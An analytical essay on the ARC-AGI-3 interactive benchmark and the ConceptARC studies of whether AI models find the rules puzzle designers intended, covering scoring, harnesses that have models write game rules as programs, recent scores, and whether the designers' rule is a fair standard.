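ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of which are not public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only in response to these actions. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out which cells form objects, how the objects behave and what the goal is.

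Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers limited the games to core knowledge, which for them includes basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to avoid similarities to existing games.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person might not finish all the levels.

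The score depends on how many actions the solver needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the solver's number of actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

The baseline is the median number of actions used by people who finished the level. A solver that uses twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Levels are weighted by their number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Time spent reasoning doesn't affect the score.

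### What clearing a level shows

Clearing the first level of a game shows very little about whether a solver understands the game. First levels work as tutorials, and random moves sometimes clear them, with a chance of 1 in 355 in the game ls20. ARC Prize required later levels to remain unbeaten after a million random moves in its tests, so a solver that clears them quickly has almost certainly found some real structure in the game. Its theory of the game may still be wrong, since a wrong theory can also lead to moves that work.

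Counting actions makes success by trial and error less likely. A 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 ranked systems by the number of levels they completed and used action counts only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, which left plenty of room for trial and error. Under the current formula, a solver loses points for moves it wastes on a wrong theory.

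But a wrong theory doesn't lower a solver's score as long as it leads to the same moves as the right one. A solver can also waste some actions and still get a perfect score, because it can earn up to 115% on a level. If it uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game, it can use 26% more on the last and still score 100% for the game.

A solver that already knows the moves doesn't need to work out a game's rules. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made. This is one reason ARC Prize bases its official scores on games it keeps private.

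### Real effects and misread games

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to find out what theories the models were forming. The team wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

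The most common failure was to notice a real effect without understanding how it fit into the game. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to recreate a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus had seen that one key turned the container and another poured paint or dipped the container in it. It never connected the two effects, and it scored 0%.

In cn04, the player has to join pieces at their connectors without overlapping them. Opus correctly inferred that it could rotate a piece and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap. It also mistook changes in the top row of the grid for a sign of progress.

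Opus cleared the first level of ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines, in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The click may actually have switched control to the other character, which could look much the same. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus changed its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. Because the first level counts for so little, Opus scored 2.04% on the game.

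Opus also formed a correct theory and then lost it in ar25, a game in which the player has to line up reflected shapes with a target. Opus identified the mirrored movement by its fourth move and cleared the first level. On the second level, it discovered after 227 moves that it could also move the mirror's axis, but then it began to reason about punching holes and flipping shapes, which the game does not involve. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on that observation.

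These cases confirm that a model can clear a level while misunderstanding the game, but they don't show how often this happens, since ARC Prize gives no counts. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct. The model did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking.

### Memory and the visual format

Some of the models' confusion may have come from the standard test setup, which discards a model's reasoning after each move except for the notes it writes in its replies. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let its later model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The model then solved all six levels of cd82, while no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. A model that keeps returning to theories it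 has already rejected may therefore have more of a problem with memory than with abstraction.

The visual format also matters. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues rebuilt five public games as short strings of text for *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of how models discover hidden rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, averaged 29 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The text versions do not reproduce the original puzzles exactly, because some of the puzzles' logic is spatial. Public games are also easier than private ones. Even so, the result suggests that the launch scores greatly understated how well models could discover rules.

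### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had models write their theory of each game as a program. Schema is a harness, which is software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The model works in four steps:

1. It writes a program that identifies the objects in the grid and predicts what each action will do.
2. Schema replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, so that the model can correct them.
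3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which uses up no actions in the real game.
4. Schema carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

The program takes the current observation oₜ, the chosen action aₜ and its own record of the situation zₜ, and predicts the next observation:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

It passes the check in the second step if its predictions match everything the model has observed so far.

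On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with the company's ordinary coding tool. It used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. ARC Prize warns against treating scores on public games as a measure of progress, because developers can study those games while designing their systems. Still, the same model did much better with Schema than with a general tool that also let it write code.

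Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. It scored 72.9% with the full system, 58.8% when it described its theory in prose instead of a program, and 62.3% without the check against past observations. In one run of ar25 without that check, the model changed its program in a way that improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with past observations from 97.7% to 65.2%.

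A program is also better evidence of the rule a model applied than a sentence written next to an answer. When a model plans by searching inside the program, the program's rule produces the moves, and anyone can read that rule or run it on a new case. Models can also choose moves without such a search, so the program doesn't always show which rule produced a move.

The programs also show that a model can have a good theory of a game and still play it slowly. In a version of Schema without the planning tools, Opus 4.8 reached the fifth level of ls20 with a program that had passed all 252 checks. It then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. If the human baseline were also 65, the 233-action run would have scored only 8% on that level.

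However, a program that matches all past observations can still be a correct-unintended rule, just as a rule that fits all the demonstrations can. In another level of ls20, a program correctly predicted 138 recorded moves, then wrongly predicted that a key would stay orange. The key turned blue when the player touched an object that changes its colour, which the program did not include. If the player had never touched that object, the error would have gone unnoticed.

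Games let a solver look for such errors deliberately. In one DiG-bench game, the player must work out which strings satisfy a hidden rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with Schema, tried strings with different letter orders and counts to distinguish between possible explanations, and found a rule that it had missed without Schema. But a solver that is trying to use as few actions as possible has no reason to test a difference that doesn't affect its next plan. Schema also supplies the ARC-AGI-3 grids as numerical colour codes, so a program could in principle still use the order of the numbers, which the symbol-substitution test removed.

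Other developers have built similar systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public-game scores of 100.0% for Tycho, which can test an executable model of the game, and 99.9% for Retrodict, which requires theories to explain the recorded history before the solver acts again.

### Current scores and unchecked rules

The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private but uses to test commercial models. The adapted setup lets models keep their reasoning between moves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists models in rough order of release.

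| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. These results show that the best models can solve both static puzzles and unfamiliar games. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows that its failures in the standard setup were not failures of competence, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

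The scores don't show which rules the models used. Nobody appears to have systematically checked whether the rules used by GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon match the intended ones, either in these games or on ARC-style tasks.

The closest evidence concerns the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports that the model described games in compact symbolic form, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track objects and plan its actions. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That would be very hard with rules as poor as Opus 4.7's, so GPT-6 Astra's rules must usually have predicted the games well. But they could still have described cells and coordinates where the designers had objects in mind.

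This will be harder to check in the setup that produces the best scores, because that setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves in a form ARC Prize cannot read. Researchers could instead ask the model to write its theory of the game as a program after it finishes playing. The game's own code gives the correct result for any action, so they could run both programs from positions the model never reached and compare the results.

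## Whether the designers' rule is the right standard

Every count of intended and unintended rules takes the designers' concept as the standard. If that standard is arbitrary, a model that states many unintended rules may only have failed to guess what the designers had in mind. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, raised this objection soon after the ConceptARC study came out. He argued that the examples do not determine the rule, and that part of the difficulty is discerning the designer's intent.

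### How many rules fit

Downes is right that the demonstrations do not determine the rule. In the earlier example with rows of three coloured cells, 2 5 8 gives 5 and 1 4 6 gives 4. Ten colours make 1,000 possible rows, and a rule assigns one of the ten colours to each row. The demonstrations fix the answer for two rows and leave 998 open, so 10⁹⁹⁸ rules fit. For the row 7 3 9, exactly a tenth of those rules give 3, a tenth give 7, and a tenth give each of the other eight colours, so the demonstrations alone give no reason to prefer any answer.

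Most of these rules are arbitrary lists that nobody would think of, but it is hard to say in general what makes a rule arbitrary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

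Whether a word looks simple depends on the words a person starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is a poor reason to reject it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it.

The solver therefore needs a principle for choosing among the rules that fit. In their instructions for the image puzzles, Beger and colleagues told the models that "there is a single rule" behind the transformations and asked for it, but did not supply such a principle.

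### Simple for whom?

The usual principle is to prefer the simplest rule. One way to measure simplicity is by the length of the shortest program that carries out the rule. Here are three rules that fit both demonstrations, written in Python:

| Rule | Program | Characters | Answer for 4 1 7 3 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second cell | `row[1]` | 6 | 1 |
| Take the second smallest digit | `sorted(row)[1]` | 14 | 3 |
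| Take the middle cell | `row[len(row)//2]` | 16 | 7 |

The intended rule has the longest program. Counting characters is crude, and the ranking depends on the language, which is Goodman's point again. A language with a built-in command for the middle of a list would change the ranking.

How simple a rule is also depends on what the solver sees. To apply the second-smallest rule to coloured squares, a person would first have to put the ten colours in order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits. A model that reads digits already has an order to use. "Take the middle cell" is about equally simple for both solvers. So a rule that would be very complicated for someone looking at colours can be as simple as the intended one for a model that reads digits.

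Algorithmic information theory, which Chollet used to define intelligence, limits how much the choice of language can matter. If K is the length of the shortest description of x, then for any two programming languages A and B

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that translates B into A. The constant is negligible for long descriptions, but the rules of these puzzles are so short that it can decide which one counts as simplest.

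People may not choose a rule only for its simplicity. In the task where a cyan line belongs either along the top or down the right side, o3 looked for a cyan cell in the grid, which is easier than judging the direction of the shapes. A person would probably still prefer a rule about direction, because the outputs differ in direction.

### Core knowledge and what people find natural

Chollet's restriction to core knowledge amounts to choosing the language for stating rules in advance. If rules may refer only to objects, small numbers and elementary geometry, colours have no order, so the second-smallest rule is excluded. But "Take the second cell" is still allowed, as are both published versions of the a85d4709 task. The restriction also assumes that everyone divides a picture into the same objects, though one person may see a plus sign where another sees two crossing bars. *Unicode Analogies*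 (Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, 2023) criticizes a related family of puzzles for implying that "objects can only be seen one way".

ARC Prize kept the restriction to elementary core knowledge for its harder puzzles. The goals in its *ARC AGI 2 Technical Report* also include making brute-force search less effective and testing the tasks on people. These steps help ensure that people can find a rule, but they do not show which rule a model found. ARC Prize does not seem to have replied publicly to the ConceptARC study.

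The 200 grid puzzles in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) represent everyday things and physical processes, such as melting ice or candles burning on a cake. The designers state that when several rules fit the examples, they choose the one most natural to people, closest to everyday concepts and least demanding to think about. Calling a rule "intended" is then a prediction about how people think, which researchers can test.

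People don't always find the rule that a puzzle's designers expect them to find. One ARCANA puzzle represents Kepler's second law, under which a line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six participants solved it, and Chen and colleagues themselves call it a little "far-fetched".

ConceptARC's rules do much better on this test. Beger and colleagues found that 2,212 of the 2,456 classifiable rules people wrote for correct grids were the intended ones. Nobody stated the intended rule for four of the 480 test cases, but these belong to four different tasks, and somebody stated it for the other test cases in each. At least one person therefore found the designers' rule for every one of the 160 tasks. The data leave out people who drew wrong grids, so they probably overstate the agreement. Still, people could hardly agree with the designers this often if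 the intended rules made sense only to the designers.

This is the best reply to Downes's objection about intent. Downes also doubts that people abstract in the way the study assumes, which is harder to settle. Beger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by LeGris and others that used a simple classifier to match people's written rules to tasks, and found that the rules drew on the expected core notions. People's descriptions of their solutions are only indirect evidence of how they reached them.

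Sometimes the intended rule is a better guide than the demonstrations. One ConceptARC task about order has a demonstration with a misplaced cell. The intended rule is strictly incorrect under the study's definitions because it does not fit every demonstration, but anyone who understood the rule would see that the mistake is in the grid.

### People saw colours and models read digits

People saw coloured squares, and might have used the same numerical patterns as the models if they had been given digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they dispute only the claim that high scores show humanlike abstraction.

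The reply works for that inference. But the February 2026 version of the study also directly compares models with people, and concludes that models seem much more likely to miss the intended abstractions. The reply does not work for that claim, which depends on whether the test was fair to both models and people.

The February version reports that Claude's and Gemini's shares of unintended rules were more than five times the human share of 2.7%. The models' shares include rules that came with wrong grids, but no human rules exist for wrong grids. Among classified rules for correct grids, the human share was 3.9%, compared with about 10% for Claude, 20% for Gemini and 21% for o3. On this measure, Claude's share was about two and a half times the human share, a smaller difference than the February figures suggest.

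Firestone describes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The digits in the models' text have an order that the colours in people's pictures lack, so the two versions do not contain the same information, even though using text for models and pictures for people might look like the third approach.

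Format can also distort comparisons between models. anokas reports hearing at a conference that giving a language model a two-dimensional grid as text is like asking people to reason in four dimensions. If so, earlier models may have reasoned better than their ARC scores suggested, and o3's score may have jumped partly because it was the first model able to handle grids of the size ARC uses. anokas considers the analogy reasonable but also asks whether the defect is in the benchmark or the model.

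A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same puzzles as colours, digits or unordered symbols. The demonstrations would fit both a spatial rule and a numerical rule, and the two rules would give different answers on the test grid. The test grid is needed because written rules can be ambiguous. Someone who sees 2 5 8 turn into 5 might write "take the middle number", which could mean the middle cell or the middle value. Given 7 3 9, they would answer 3 if they meant the cell and 7 if they meant the value. Comparing digits with symbols would separate the effect of numerical order from the effect of removing the colours.

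The experiment could be small. Suppose 5% of people gave the digit-order answer by accident when they saw colours, and 20% gave it when they saw digits. With about 75 people in each group, each solving one such puzzle, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The objection to the scores would hold with either result. If people ignored the order of the digits, the models would really differ from people in this respect. If people used it as often as models do, the text version would be a poor test of the intended concepts for any solver. The digits also explain only some of the models' unintended rules, since the share of such rules hardly fell when the models worked from images.

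Researchers could also tell the models what standard they will apply. The image instructions asked for the rule but not for one that a person would find natural, and adding that request would be easy. Since o3 stated the intended rule for most test cases on at least one run, it may have given other rules only because nothing in the instructions favored the intended one. If o3 stated the intended rule much more often after such a request, that would support this explanation.

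### A strange rule that works

Millière and Rathkopf describe a form of anthropocentric bias in which researchers dismiss a machine's strategy as incompetent just because people would do the task differently. The strongest example among the ConceptARC rules involves containment.

A point is outside a closed line if some path leads from it arbitrarily far away without crossing the line. On a grid, this means a background cell is inside a closed shape if no path through background cells connects it to the grid's border. This definition is correct, whereas a shape's density only correlates with its position in a pile. People use something like this definition too, since they have to trace a way out of a tangled outline to tell whether a point is inside.

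Whether a cell counts as inside a shape depends on which steps a path can take. If four cells surround a fifth, one on each side, the centre is inside if paths can move only up, down, left and right, but outside if they can also move diagonally, because neighbouring cells in the ring touch only at their corners. A shape that uses the border of the grid as one of its sides encloses nothing by this definition, though a person might disagree.

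Gemini's rule for blackening magenta cells that touch open background was an imperfect version of this idea, because it missed the middle of thick shapes. Letting the path run through magenta cells as well as black ones fixes this. The centre of a solid magenta square in the open then connects to the border, while magenta cells inside a closed shape of another colour still do not. The repaired rule works for magenta shapes of any thickness and does not use the concept of an object.

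Beger and colleagues give Gemini's rule as an example of a correct-unintended rule. They also list finding paths to the grid's edge among the "unintended abstractions" that models use for many purposes. The label is fair for the rule Gemini stated, because that rule fails on thick shapes. It would be harder to defend for the repaired version. A sound rule about paths defines the inside as a programmer would, and the team accepted a similar definition of the middle, o3's "middle element of the 1-D input list", as the intended rule.

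Relabelling such rules would not change the main results much. In the main text runs, the three models stated 312 correct-unintended rules. They gave 90 answers to tasks about inside and outside. At most 45% of those answers had unintended rules, because the three concepts with the highest shares all had at least 45% and this concept was not among them. So at most about 40 of the 312 rules came from those tasks. Even if all of them were sound path rules, the total would fall by only 13%. Models also used paths on other concepts, so a few more labels might deserve another look.

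### Rules that carry over and rules people recognize

The containment case shows that one label can cover two separate questions: whether a rule still works on new grids and whether people would recognize it as describing the puzzle.

| Rule that fits its demonstrations | Carries over to new grids? | Would people recognize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | Yes | Yes |
| Blacken magenta cells that have a black or magenta path to the border | Yes | Perhaps, with some thought |
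| Take the second cell | Only if the rows stay the same length | Yes |
| Take the second smallest digit | Only by coincidence | Not from the colours |

The correct-unintended label covers both "take the second cell" and "take the second smallest digit", and it could also cover the path rule. The three models' test grids were right only 51% of the time with such rules, compared with 89% with intended ones. But a reader who assumes that a rule with this label fails on new grids would be wrong about half the time on the grids in the study.

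If we only want correct output, a rule that works on new grids is enough, and researchers can check that with more test grids, without reading any rules. Beger and colleagues accept in the February version that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences, which can be tested on other proteins.

In a puzzle, only the designer's rule determines the correct next answer. The answer for 7 3 9 is 3 because the designer meant the middle cell, but it would be 7 if the designer had meant the second smallest digit. Whether a solver's rule carries over to new examples therefore also depends on the designer's intention, although the rule only has to produce the designer's answers and can use a different concept to do so.

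Chen and colleagues use this looser standard in ARCANA. A solver may see a claw or a pair of chopsticks in a puzzle, as long as both readings lead to the same transformation. People can solve the Kepler puzzle by noticing that the purple area stays the same size, without knowing any astronomy.

In many practical requests, as in these puzzles, the person has a particular rule in mind. For example, someone might edit two files and ask a model to make the same change to a thousand others. A model that picks a different rule may damage files that differ from the two examples. If the model can state its rule in terms the person recognizes, the person can catch the mistake before the model changes any files.

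Researchers could measure recognition directly by giving people a model's stated rule and a new input, without any demonstrations, and checking whether they draw the right output. "Remove the top and bottom objects" would pass easily, while o3's long procedure for trimming repeated rows probably would not. This test would rely less on annotators' views of what counts as the designers' concept.

*On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026) recommends assessing how well systems handle variations of a task and how they solve it, as well as their accuracy. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote, Mitchell has also argued that shortcuts are one reason benchmark scores can overestimate ability.

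### From "shortcuts" to "domain-specific concepts"

Beger and colleagues have changed how they describe unintended rules in their work on ConceptARC. In their 2025 preliminary study of o3, they contrasted the intended abstractions with "shallower, less generalizable 'shortcuts'". The abstract of the February 2026 version of their larger study, which covers three models' rules, still refers to "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In a later revision, they use the phrase "less abstract, more domain-specific concepts" instead.

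The new wording, "domain-specific", is easier to defend than "shortcut". "Shortcut" suggests a rule that will fail on a new case, which is true of rules based on the order of colour codes but not of a sound rule about paths. "Domain-specific" means that the rule relies on features peculiar to these puzzles. That clearly describes colour codes, which mean nothing outside ARC's files. It fits containment less well, since a sheep inside a fence and a cell inside a ring are both inside because they have no way out.

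The team still uses the older term "shortcuts" in the revised appendices for unintended rules in general, including those that depend on numerical codes. But it says it does not regard correct-unintended rules as incorrect, only as different from the rule the designer intended.
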